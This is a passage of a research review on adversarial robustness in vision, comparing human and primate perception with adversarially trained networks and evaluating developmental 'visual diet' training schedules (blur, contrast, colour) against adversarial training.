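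People may also ignore such patterns because they cannot see them, in which case they would not need to learn that the patterns are unreliable. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that non-robust features are real and useful, and that people may miss them because human sight is not sharp enough or because the mind cannot take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. In the *Distill* discussion, Hendrycks and Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify photographs from their finest detail alone, which is consistent with this explanation.

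The tiger story has a related weakness as an argument about training data, because it explains why natural selection would favour animals that attend to large moving shapes. A child may be born with a visual system that already does this. If so, decades of video alone would not give an ordinary network what evolution gave the child. Experience and inheritance are hard to separate in people because every child who learns to see also has a human eye and brain.

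With networks, researchers can at least separate the effects of limiting what the network sees during training from the effects of a permanent limit. Blurring the early training images tests whether poor sight in infancy leaves a lasting preference for coarse patterns. Keeping an eye-like filter in place at test time tests whether the network, like an adult, is safer because some of the attacker's changes never reach it. If only the permanent filter helps, the protection comes from the filtering and does not depend on what the network learned. A fair test of such a filter needs an adaptive attack, which takes the filter into account.

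## How robust people and adversarially trained networks are

Researchers can judge a new set of human-like visual training data against human vision, which the data imitates, and against adversarial training, which has produced the most robust image classifiers on the public rankings. They know much more about how robust adversarially trained networks are than about how robust people are, because they can attack a network directly but can only approximate an attack on a person.

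### What people see in a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial images made for networks also mislead people. They had no access to a brain's gradients, so they relied on transfer. An image that fools many networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen, and it might fool a person too. They optimised each image against ten ImageNet networks, and put a filter in front of each network that blurs a picture increasingly toward its edges, as the eye does.

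The 38 participants sorted pictures into one of two categories (cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, or broccoli or cabbage). Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. Such brief viewing leaves the brain little time for feedback between its visual areas, so it should process the picture more like an ordinary network, in which signals run only forward. People also make some mistakes on unaltered pictures when they see them so briefly, which makes a small drop in accuracy easier to measure.

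Most people did worse on the adversarial pictures than on control pictures with the same pattern turned upside down: 22 of 35 people for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment, with the same number of people in each task. Its 95% confidence interval for the extra errors caused by the upright pattern is 4 to 9 percentage points.

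In a second test, neither of the two answers was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane altered toward "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the targeted answer more than half the time in all three tasks, whereas a pattern that only spoiled the picture would not favour either answer. The bias was statistically significant only in their quick answers, not their slow ones.

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why the pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Feedback connections in the brain may make people more robust, given enough time. Or people may remain highly vulnerable, but images made to fool networks without feedback may not transfer to a brain that is using feedback. If the first explanation is right, an ordinary network would still lack part of what protects people, whatever pictures it was trained on.

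### Unlimited time and a forced choice

To look for an effect under more natural viewing, Veerabadran and colleagues first repeated the cat-or-dog task without a time limit, at the same large budget of 32 steps out of 255. Fifty people misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Some of that gap may arise because the adversarial pattern covers parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, which the controls' upside-down pattern would cover less often.

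Their main experiments used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and a different task. People saw two copies of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". In some blocks of trials people had to choose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the copy that looked more like a truck. Their choices for the same pair changed with the question, so they were not just picking the clearer or less distorted picture.

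At the smallest budget, the 389 participants in this experiment agreed with the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the images agreed with it on 85.3%. The human bias grew with the budget and averaged about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across all four budgets.

The 52% is a preference rate, not an error rate. Both pictures show an omelette, so the omelette doesn't help viewers choose between them, and a very faint influence can affect the choice. If a viewer's sense of which copy is more cat-like varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, a 52% rate means that the perturbation moves the centre of the curve by about 0.05 standard deviations. A rate of 85.3% would take a shift of about 1.05. If the viewer had to say whether one picture showed an omelette or a cat, the visible omelette would easily outweigh a shift of 0.05. When Veerabadran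 and colleagues asked people to classify single images, the participants made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps.

The experiment therefore shows that people are slightly sensitive to the same patterns that networks use, not that people have a robust accuracy of 48%. This sensitivity counts against the idea, raised by some readers of Ilyas and colleagues, that people cannot see those patterns at all.

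In another experiment, they made adversarial images at 16 steps with two networks of similar accuracy. One was convolutional, and the other used self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. People judged the self-attention network's images to be more like the target class in roughly 60% to 63% of pairs. That network had a somewhat higher shape bias (46.9% against 41.7%), and its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. The experiment compared only two networks, so something other than shape bias may explain people's judgments.

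Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons why people respond so much more weakly than networks to adversarial perturbations. People learn from richer experience, use vision for many purposes, represent a scene's depth and its separate objects, and have feedback connections. Only the first reason concerns the visual data people learn from. To support it, the paper cites studies in which networks became more robust with larger training sets, but this doesn't show that human-like images help.

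### Predicting a network's answer

In other studies, people try to work out how a network will label an image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people's choices reliably agreed with the network's labels for many kinds of image, including collages of object features, patterns like television static, handwritten digits, photographs and 3D objects. They conclude that people and networks give weight to some of the same features, or at least that people can do so when asked.

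In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) object that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. Much of the remaining agreement looked like educated guessing from colour or other superficial cues, helped by a short list of possible answers. They ran five experiments that varied the images, the answer options, the attack algorithm and the network's training data. When they controlled these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

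Even strong agreement between people's guesses and a network's labels would be weak evidence about human robustness. A person can guess that a network would label some yellow and black stripes "school bus" without seeing a bus in them. Veerabadran and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using perturbations faint enough to look like noise, which give people fewer obvious cues to guess from.

### Why nobody can run a white-box attack on a person

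A white-box attack needs a gradient, which nobody can compute for a person because nobody knows the strengths of the brain's connections or has a formula for how the brain turns a picture into an answer.

Estimating the gradient from people's behaviour is also impractical. A 256 by 256 colour picture has 196,608 colour values. An experimenter who changed them one at a time would need at least that many trials to estimate a single gradient, and far more in practice because human answers vary. Participants in the study by Elsayed and colleagues each completed between 140 and 950 trials.

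Experiments on people therefore use attacks that weren't made for people, so they can only give a lower bound on how vulnerable people are. That bound could be loose. Nakkiran's examples almost always fooled the network they were made for but almost never fooled another, and if people had weaknesses that specific to them, no attack made for a network would find them.

How vulnerable people appear also depends on which network is used to make the perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues as finding that small perturbations mislead people more easily when they come from a network already made robust. Extra viewing time may not help people categorize these images correctly. Earlier studies may therefore have overstated the human advantage by using ordinary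 networks to make the images.

### An attack on monkey neurons

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closest to a white-box attack on a primate, in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects, and compared these sites with units in the last layer before a network's output.

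For each site or unit $i$, they measured the largest change in response $r_i$ that they could produce within an L2 budget, averaged over pictures:

$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon}\big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is how much the response normally varies across unaltered pictures. Dividing by it puts a neuron's response, measured in spikes per second, on the same scale as a network's response, which has arbitrary units.

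To search for perturbations, Guo and colleagues built a substitute for the monkey's neurons by adding an output for each of the 21 sites to an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each day they ran PGD on this model, showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each, and retrained the model on the recorded responses. The attacks improved over six days. With perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 1, which is smaller than the change from turning one black pixel white, the neural responses changed 2.7 times as much on the last day as on the second.

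Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. Those two networks had been trained against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3, which is equivalent to changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by about two steps out of 255.

Small perturbations could also override a site's category preference. A change of about 4 in L2 distance was enough, on average, to make a picture from a site's least preferred category produce as strong a response as one from its favourite. At a distance of 10, such pictures drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their favourite categories. The altered pictures usually did not look like members of the favourite category.

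Guo and colleagues attacked the networks using their true gradients but the monkey's neurons using an approximate model, so better attacks on the same sites could only make the neurons look more sensitive. The comparison also bears on the argument about visual diet, because the monkey had learned to see from continuous, first-person experience, yet its neurons were no more stable than the units of networks adversarially trained on shuffled photographs.

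This does not show that these networks recognise objects as robustly as a monkey does. Each perturbation targeted one site, but recognition draws on many, and an attack that disturbs one may have little effect on most of the others. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the monkey mistook the altered pictures for something else. They also counted spikes only from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared, so they would have missed any slower correction by feedback. Stable unit responses do not guarantee stable answers in networks, because adversarially trained networks still lose a large share of their correct answers under attack.

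### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss small even on the worst permitted version of each picture:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each picture in a batch against the current weights, updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, and repeats this with the next batch. The trainer has to compute new perturbations after each update because the old ones may no longer fool the network, and the network may have acquired new weaknesses.

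Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues use the common recipe of ten PGD steps per picture, with a step size of 2/255 and a total budget of 8/255. Each update with this recipe takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust networks also benefit from more weights and more pictures, which multiplies the computation again.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, the public model collection of Croce and colleagues lists an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 64.02%. On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained networks lose almost no clean accuracy, but they are much larger and trained on many extra pictures. Trainers can adjust the balance between clean accuracy and robustness with a loss function such as TRADES, which combines performance on clean and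 attacked pictures.

### Current figures

The table gives accuracy on the two rankings most relevant to visual diets, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings. A model's robust accuracy is its lowest accuracy under any accepted attack.

| Ranking and network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255: leader (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255: adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
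| ImageNet, 4/255: ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: leader (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% |

The newest entries on both lists date from 2024, so the lists may omit stronger, newer networks. The ImageNet leader is a large self-attention network that differs from ResNet-50 in much more than its training method, so the fair comparison for a ResNet-50 trained on a new visual diet is with the two ResNet-50 rows. A diet that raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from zero to 10% would have a real effect but would still be far behind adversarial training.

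RobustBench accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output for the same picture every time, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. These rules exclude many defences that only hinder gradient-based attacks. An ordinary classifier trained on unusual pictures would normally meet all three conditions, so AutoAttack is a reasonable first test for it. A classifier that imitates eye movements by sampling random places in the picture would fail the second condition, because its output can vary.

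AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for accepted networks. The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry is the leading network with a component called MeanSparse added after training. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smooth approximation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the leading network's score. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used adversarial examples generated against the network it was built on.

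Adversarial training also doesn't reliably improve robustness to image corruptions. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures under the heaviest level of artificial fog, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across the corruptions in that test set. But on the ImageNet version, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 39.48% and a wider, adversarially trained one only 36.09%. A ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both ordinary and painting-style pictures scores 45.76%. A visual diet could therefore beat adversarial training on fog and noise and still fail completely under PGD.

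### A possible ceiling near 90%

Even on CIFAR-10, the best network still fails on more than a quarter of attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation would solve the problem. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted the resulting loss with formulas such as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

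where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large they became. The values of $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones.

The fitted curves helped in choosing a better balance between network size and data, which led to the 73.71% in the table. That network used 300 million synthetic pictures and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The curves also predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Reaching the paper's estimate of human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors now common in AI. This is a very long extrapolation that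 assumes the same training method and type of network.

To interpret the ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 tried to classify these altered pictures. The people got about 64% right on average, which would put their accuracy on the whole set at 90.46% if they classified the other 7,371 pictures perfectly. Their accuracy was about 25% higher on the unaltered versions of the difficult pictures, so the small size of CIFAR-10 pictures doesn't fully explain the low score.

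The attack behind the 90.46% targeted the network, so the figure doesn't measure human robust accuracy. An attack aimed at people might fool them much more often. The figure also assumes a perfect score on the remaining pictures, which is generous. There were only three observers, all from the team, so the close match with the predicted ceiling could be partly luck.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four observers named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had in effect drawn a new object. Calling the network's answer a mistake makes little sense in these cases.

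Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Most of the gap remains, but a perfect score on the original ranking would require a network to name objects that people can no longer see. Adversarial training makes invalid pictures more common, because attacks on robust networks tend to change pictures in ways that are meaningful to people. Bartoldson and colleagues do not establish how much invalid pictures distort other rankings, including ImageNet, where the pictures are larger and the usual attack budget is half as large.

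## Experiments that degrade images to match a child's developing sight

Newborns see poorly because the retina and visual brain areas are still immature. The adaptive initial degradation hypothesis holds that this poor start is useful because a visual system that cannot yet make out fine detail has to recognise things by their overall arrangement, and may keep doing so after its sight sharpens. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) argued for the hypothesis as it applies to blur and face recognition in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*.

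The human evidence comes from children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens until a surgeon removes them. These children later have trouble with configural face analysis, judging a face by the spacing and arrangement of its parts. According to *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the children can tell faces apart by local features but fail to notice changes in configuration.

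The usual explanation is a critical period, an age at which the brain needs visual input to develop normally. Maurer and Lewis (2013), in *Sensitive Periods in Visual Development*, hold that the coarse, high-contrast patterns newborns can see prepare the visual system for later fine acuity and expert face processing. On this account, the cataract caused the harm by blocking those patterns. Vogelsang and colleagues propose that the harm came after surgery. By then the retina had matured, so the child's first clear images were much sharper than a newborn's. Studying the children cannot show which explanation is right, because every child who started with unusually sharp sight had also missed months or years of seeing.

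The second explanation fits somewhat better with evidence cited by Cai and colleagues that children who first see with mature colour receptors recognise grey pictures much less well than coloured ones. A typical newborn has little colour vision and so has to learn to use differences in brightness. A general loss of early vision would not obviously affect grey pictures more than coloured ones.

Some people's sight never sharpens as a child's normally does. *Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy* tested people who have relied since birth on rods, the receptors that serve vision in dim light and carry no colour. Their acuity was between 6/60 and 6/100, which means they must stand 6 metres from something that others can make out at 60 to 100 metres. In dim light, where everyone depends on rods, they did about as well as people with normal sight on high-level visual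 tasks. Lifelong blur therefore need not prevent someone from learning to read or recognise faces, but the study doesn't show whether blur followed by sharpness is better than sharpness throughout.

### Blur first, in a network trained on faces

A network can be trained on sharp images from the start, without a prior period of blindness, which allows a test that isn't possible with the children. Vogelsang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on faces. Healio's *Initial blurry vision in infants fundamental to normal visual development* (2019) describes three of the training orders: blurred then sharp images, sharp then blurred, and sharp only.

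The networks that started with blur developed larger receptive fields, so their units combined information from larger areas of the picture. They also performed better across a range of resolutions. Vogelsang and colleagues concluded that early blur leads to the wide spatial processing that configural face judgments need. The National Eye Institute, which funded the work, suggested that the idea might extend to hearing, since a fetus hears the outside world muffled by fluid and a premature baby does not.

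Gal Katzhendler and Daphna Weinshall disputed the benefit of starting with blur in *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* (2019). Networks trained on many resolutions do better when tested on many resolutions, so a network trained only on sharp images is at a disadvantage whether or not starting with blur helps. When they adjusted the method to account for this, using the same network and data, the advantage of starting with blur disappeared. They also tested whether larger receptive fields could explain the children's difficulties, and again found no benefit from low initial acuity.

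Training in the reversed order does not answer this objection, because a network that ends its training on blurred faces may have lost some of its ability to use sharp ones. Its poor results would then reflect the last images it trained on. Vogelsang and colleagues suggested in reply that low-resolution images might be a common starting point for handling many kinds of image change, though they acknowledged that nobody had rigorously demonstrated this. They also suggested that the blurred-to-sharp sequence may be a compromise between good performance and what is biologically possible. An immature eye produces blurred images automatically, but nothing in a child's life mixes sharp and blurred vision from day to day.

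The effect of early blur also depends on the task. Networks trained on blurred and then sharp images stay tolerant of blur when the images show faces, but lose this tolerance when they show objects. Faces all share one layout, so their coarse structure remains informative even when fine detail becomes available. For many objects, fine detail may be more informative, so training on sharp images would lead the network to rely on it.

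The effect of early blur can also depend on colour. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* used Ecoset, a collection of images from everyday categories, and found that brief early blur helped a network learn basic categories such as "dog". The advantage lasted through the rest of training and into learning finer distinctions, but it appeared only when the images were grey. An experiment that changed only blur could therefore have missed it.

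Neuroscience News' *Blurry Beginnings Shape Brain's Visual Pathways* reports a later extension of the hypothesis, in which networks trained on low-quality images and then high-quality ones developed units resembling two specialised pathways in the brain. None of this early work on faces and categories measures resistance to adversarial attack.

### How the developmental visual diet works

Lu and colleagues combine blur, contrast and colour in one training schedule, the developmental visual diet (DVD). They degrade each training picture to suit a simulated age, which advances from birth to 25 years. To decide how much to degrade the picture at each age, they fitted smooth curves to published measurements of human vision. All the tests use ordinary, sharp pictures, so any protection must come from what the network learned, not from an eye-like filter that removes an attacker's changes before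 they reach the network.

The first step is blur. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and its standard deviation $\sigma$, in pixels, sets how far the average reaches. For a picture $w$ pixels wide and a person with acuity $x$, written as a fraction such as 20/600, the rule is

$$\sigma(w,x) = \frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\cdot x}$$

The constants make $\sigma$ equal to 4 for 20/600 vision and an image 100 pixels wide. For an image 224 pixels wide, the blur is about 9 pixels at 20/600, 0.9 at 20/60 and a hardly noticeable 0.3 at 20/20.

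The second step imitates contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences between light and dark. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, some coarse and some fine, each with its own power. Lu and colleagues delete every pattern whose power falls below a threshold and turn the rest back into a picture. At age $t$ in months, the threshold is

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

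Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture, and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth. The denominator stays at 1 until $\lambda$ months of age and then grows, which lowers the threshold further.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.0001 and $\lambda$ is 150. For a newborn with a contrast sensitivity near zero, the threshold removes any pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest one. The threshold falls to 0.00004 of the maximum power if sensitivity reaches 0.6 at five years, and to about 0.000003 if it reaches 0.95 at twenty years, when almost every pattern remains in the image.

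Blur removes fine patterns regardless of their contrast, while the contrast threshold removes faint patterns of any width, so it can erase a faint grain but keep bold stripes of the same width. This could matter for adversarial robustness, because a small perturbation can cancel or reverse a faint pattern more easily than a strong one. Removing faint patterns early in training might therefore keep a network from relying on some of its most fragile features.

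The third step fades the colour. If $S_t$ is colour sensitivity at age $t$, from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult, the network receives a blend of the grey and coloured versions of the picture:

$$I_t = (1-S_t)\,I_{\text{gray}} + S_t\,I_{\text{RGB}}$$

The last setting, $\alpha$, is the number of simulated months in each epoch (one complete pass through the training pictures). All the networks trained for 300 epochs, so development takes the whole of training at one month per epoch and ends after 75 epochs at four months per epoch. Lu and colleagues tried combinations of four values of $\alpha$, four of $\beta$ and three of $\lambda$ on a reduced version of Ecoset with 280,000 pictures. They chose one network that favoured shape (DVD-S), one that favoured accuracy (DVD-P) and one that balanced the two (DVD-B), and used their settings on the larger datasets.

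| Training | Months per epoch ($\alpha$) | Starting threshold ($\beta$) | $\lambda$ | Epochs to reach 25 years | Shape bias on full Ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | – | – | 0.34 |
| DVD-P | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | 75 | 0.70 |
| DVD-B | 2 | 0.0001 | 150 | 150 | 0.83 |
| DVD-S | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 300 | 0.90 |

### Shape bias and hidden shapes

The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 63.0% of the Ecoset test pictures correctly. DVD-P classified 65.0% correctly and had more than double the shape bias. DVD-B's accuracy was about 4.3 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. DVD-S reached the human range of shape bias, which averages 0.88 in children aged four to six and about 0.96 in adults.

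Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly for their shape bias on the reduced dataset, so the scores there are probably somewhat inflated. The results on the full Ecoset and on ImageNet, where the three variants ranked in the same order, are a fairer test. DVD-B also raised the shape bias of eight other network designs, including self-attention networks, and of networks trained without labels. Most of these results come from one training run each, but the increases are large and consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

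DVD-B had acquired a strong shape bias by about 20 months of simulated age (the tenth epoch, at two months per epoch) and kept it as the images grew sharper and more colourful. Lu and colleagues compare this with children, who show a preference for shape at around two years. The match in age depends on the chosen value of $\alpha$, so the persistence of the bias is more informative. In the linear worked example about shared noise, enough clean training at the end would undo the effect of earlier noise. The deep networks did not return to relying on texture, at least within the training length and at the small learning rate that Lu and colleagues used.

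DVD-B's shape bias is only slightly higher than the 81% scored by the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on painting-style pictures. A high shape bias does not mean that a network recognises shapes well, so Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a scene form a hidden shape. For example, the buildings and streets of a medieval village might form the outline of a cat. Shape recall is the share of pictures for which the network names the hidden shape, and scene recall is the share for which it names the setting.

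| Network | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 8.71% |
| ResNet-50 trained on painting-style pictures | 14.32% |
| DVD-P | 16.43% |
| Large self-attention network (ViT-L) | 17.13% |
| DVD-S | 36.21% |

The painting-style network did little better than ordinary networks, despite its high shape bias. It had learned to ignore surface texture on a single object, but apparently not to combine separate parts of a scene into one shape. DVD-S did much better, and its scene recall fell to 20.07%, against roughly 60% for the other networks. It still missed almost two thirds of the hidden shapes. In heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each network's answers, DVD-B relied on parts spread along an object's shape, while the ordinary network relied more on small patches and the background.

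Lu and colleagues also report that DVD-S beat three general-purpose AI models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o (15.17%), Llama 4 Scout (12.47%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.24%). This comparison is weak because the prompt in their methods asks only for one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, although they say they explicitly prompted these models to spot the shape. A model that recognized both the village and the cat could reasonably have named something in the village.

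### Contrast and blur

Previous studies of early visual experience focused on blur. Lu and colleagues tested which degradations mattered by training networks on every combination of blur, reduced contrast and reduced colour, using the DVD-B settings. In this experiment, ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34, and all three degradations together gave 0.85. Reduced contrast alone gave 0.73, while blur alone gave 0.41 and blur with reduced colour gave 0.44.

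Their explanation is that a coarse pattern does not always outline an object. When they separated a picture's coarse patterns by strength, the strong ones kept its overall structure and the weak ones looked like uneven texture. Blurring keeps both, but the contrast threshold removes the weak ones. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity in people, so the network trains for longer on pictures with reduced contrast than on badly blurred ones.

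Reducing contrast might have a larger effect than blur because of what it removes or because the schedule applies it for longer, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues also tuned the strength and timing of the contrast threshold, with shape bias as one of their criteria, but set the amount of blur directly from acuity measurements. Fine patterns in photographs tend to have low contrast, so the threshold also removes much of the fine detail that blur would remove. Stronger or longer blur might close some of the gap.

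The exact form of the threshold seems to matter less. A gradual cutoff gave similar results to a sharp one, as did a version in which sensitivity varied with how fine the pattern was. Lu and colleagues describe the diet as an approximation of what infants see, and these checks suggest that its benefits do not depend on getting the details of infant vision right.

### Resistance to corruption and attack

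The diet improves robustness to image corruption. Lu and colleagues tested 16 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. At high severity, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under compression and similar losses of quality. As blur increased, its accuracy fell roughly the way people's does.

Three of their adversarial tests use the network's gradients. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes a single step along the gradient itself instead of its sign. At the strongest settings, the results were:

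| Attack | Largest budget | Ordinary network | DVD-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.001 | 17% | 40% |
| FGM | 0.3 | 13% | 32% |
| PGD | 0.001 | 11% | 39% |

These are real improvements under white-box attack, averaged over three training runs, but the attack budgets are tiny. The FGSM and PGD budget of 0.001 is about a sixteenth of the 4/255 used in RobustBench's ImageNet ranking. If the FGM budgets are L2 distances, as is usual for that attack, 0.3 is a tenth of the budget used to train the networks that Guo and colleagues compared with monkey neurons.

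A rough calculation gives little reason to expect DVD-B to do well at the standard budget of 4/255. If the networks in the table are the ones trained on Ecoset, with clean accuracies of 63.0% and about 58.7%, then under PGD at 0.001 DVD-B keeps about two thirds of its correct answers and the ordinary network keeps less than a fifth. If each further 0.001 removed the same proportion again, DVD-B could withstand a perturbation about four times as large as the ordinary network could for the same proportional loss, but its accuracy at 4/255 would be only about 0.1%. Real accuracy curves need not follow this rule, but the estimate is far below the 34.96% that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores at 4/255 on ImageNet.

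The attacks may also have missed some adversarial examples. PGD should usually do more damage than FGSM with the same budget. It lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 6 points more than FGSM did, but DVD-B's by only 1 point more. This small difference may be harmless, because the loss can be almost linear over such a short distance, in which case one step works about as well as many. It could also mean that PGD did not find the best direction for DVD-B. Lu and colleagues list the budgets but not the number of steps or step size, and they tried no adaptive attack.

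A stronger test of DVD-B would use more PGD steps, several random starts, a second loss function and AutoAttack, and would increase the perturbation budget until accuracy reached zero. If accuracy stayed high at budgets large enough to turn one object into another, the attack would be flawed.

The other three tests, the "black-box attacks", add random noise, so they measure corruption robustness. DVD-B was about 50% more accurate than the ordinary network under strong Gaussian and uniform noise, and about three times as accurate under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

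Contrast was again the most useful part of the diet. It helped against most corruptions and the gradient attacks, while blur and colour mainly helped with some forms of blur and with JPEG compression. Combining all three worked best. Resistance to attack also generally rose from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S, in the same order as shape bias. This is consistent with the idea that relying on shape makes a network more robust, but a longer period of degraded training could also explain both increases.

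### Comparison with adversarial training

Lu and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, using PGD with budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks resisted the gradient attacks well but did worse than DVD-B under random noise. With strong impulse noise, DVD-B was about twice as accurate. DVD-B also matched or beat the adversarially trained networks on most natural corruptions, but did worse on JPEG compression. Adversarial training took 4.62 times as much computing time as DVD-B.

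On this basis, Lu and colleagues call the diet a competitive alternative to adversarial training. That is fair for noise, weather and blur, and the diet needs considerably less computation. But the claim is misleading for adversarial robustness, because the diet's advantage in this comparison comes from tests without an attacker. Their description of the diet as the more general defence is misleading for the same reason.

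The developmental diet could also be combined with adversarial training, since it only changes the training images. A useful experiment would compare ordinary adversarial training with adversarial training on the developmental schedule, using the same perturbation limit and total computation. Even a small gain in robustness at 4/255 would show that the diet adds robustness that adversarial training alone does not.

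### Infant-like image quality without labels

Lu and colleagues mostly trained their networks with labels, which a baby does not have. Cai and colleagues used self-supervised learning on video. Their CATDiet combines three changes, for colour, acuity and time:

- The colour part starts with pictures that have between 20% and 36% of their original colour, and rises to full colour in five stages.
- The acuity part starts with a blur of 4 pixels on pictures 224 pixels wide and falls to none, also in five stages. By the formula of Lu and colleagues, 4 pixels corresponds to about 20/270 vision, a milder blur than their 20/600 example.
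- The time part rewards the network for giving similar representations to neighbouring frames of the same video.

The full schedule lasts 30 epochs, with the longest stages at the start. CombDiet then trains for another 70 epochs, representing mature vision, with the random alterations usual in self-supervised learning. It keeps the temporal component throughout.

Cai and colleagues took their first set of videos from CO3D, in which a camera circles one object at a time. They used ten frames from each circle, so neighbouring frames are about 36 degrees apart. This gives the network different views of one object, but much less continuity than a child gets from walking round a chair. Halving or doubling the spacing between frames made little difference to the results.

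To test what a network had learned, they froze its weights and trained a simple classifier on top, a standard method called a linear probe. They then measured mean corruption error, which compares the network's mistakes with those of AlexNet, an older network:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

$E_{s,c}$ is the share of wrong answers for corruption $c$ at severity $s$. A score of 100 means the network does as badly as AlexNet on average, and lower is better.

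A ResNet trained with SimCLR, a common self-supervised method, had an error of 84.8 with only the colour part, 86.9 with only the acuity part and 86.2 with only the time part. With all three, the error fell to 72.0 and accuracy on clean pictures rose to 72.9%, compared with 68.5% for the best single part.

### Mixed results on shape

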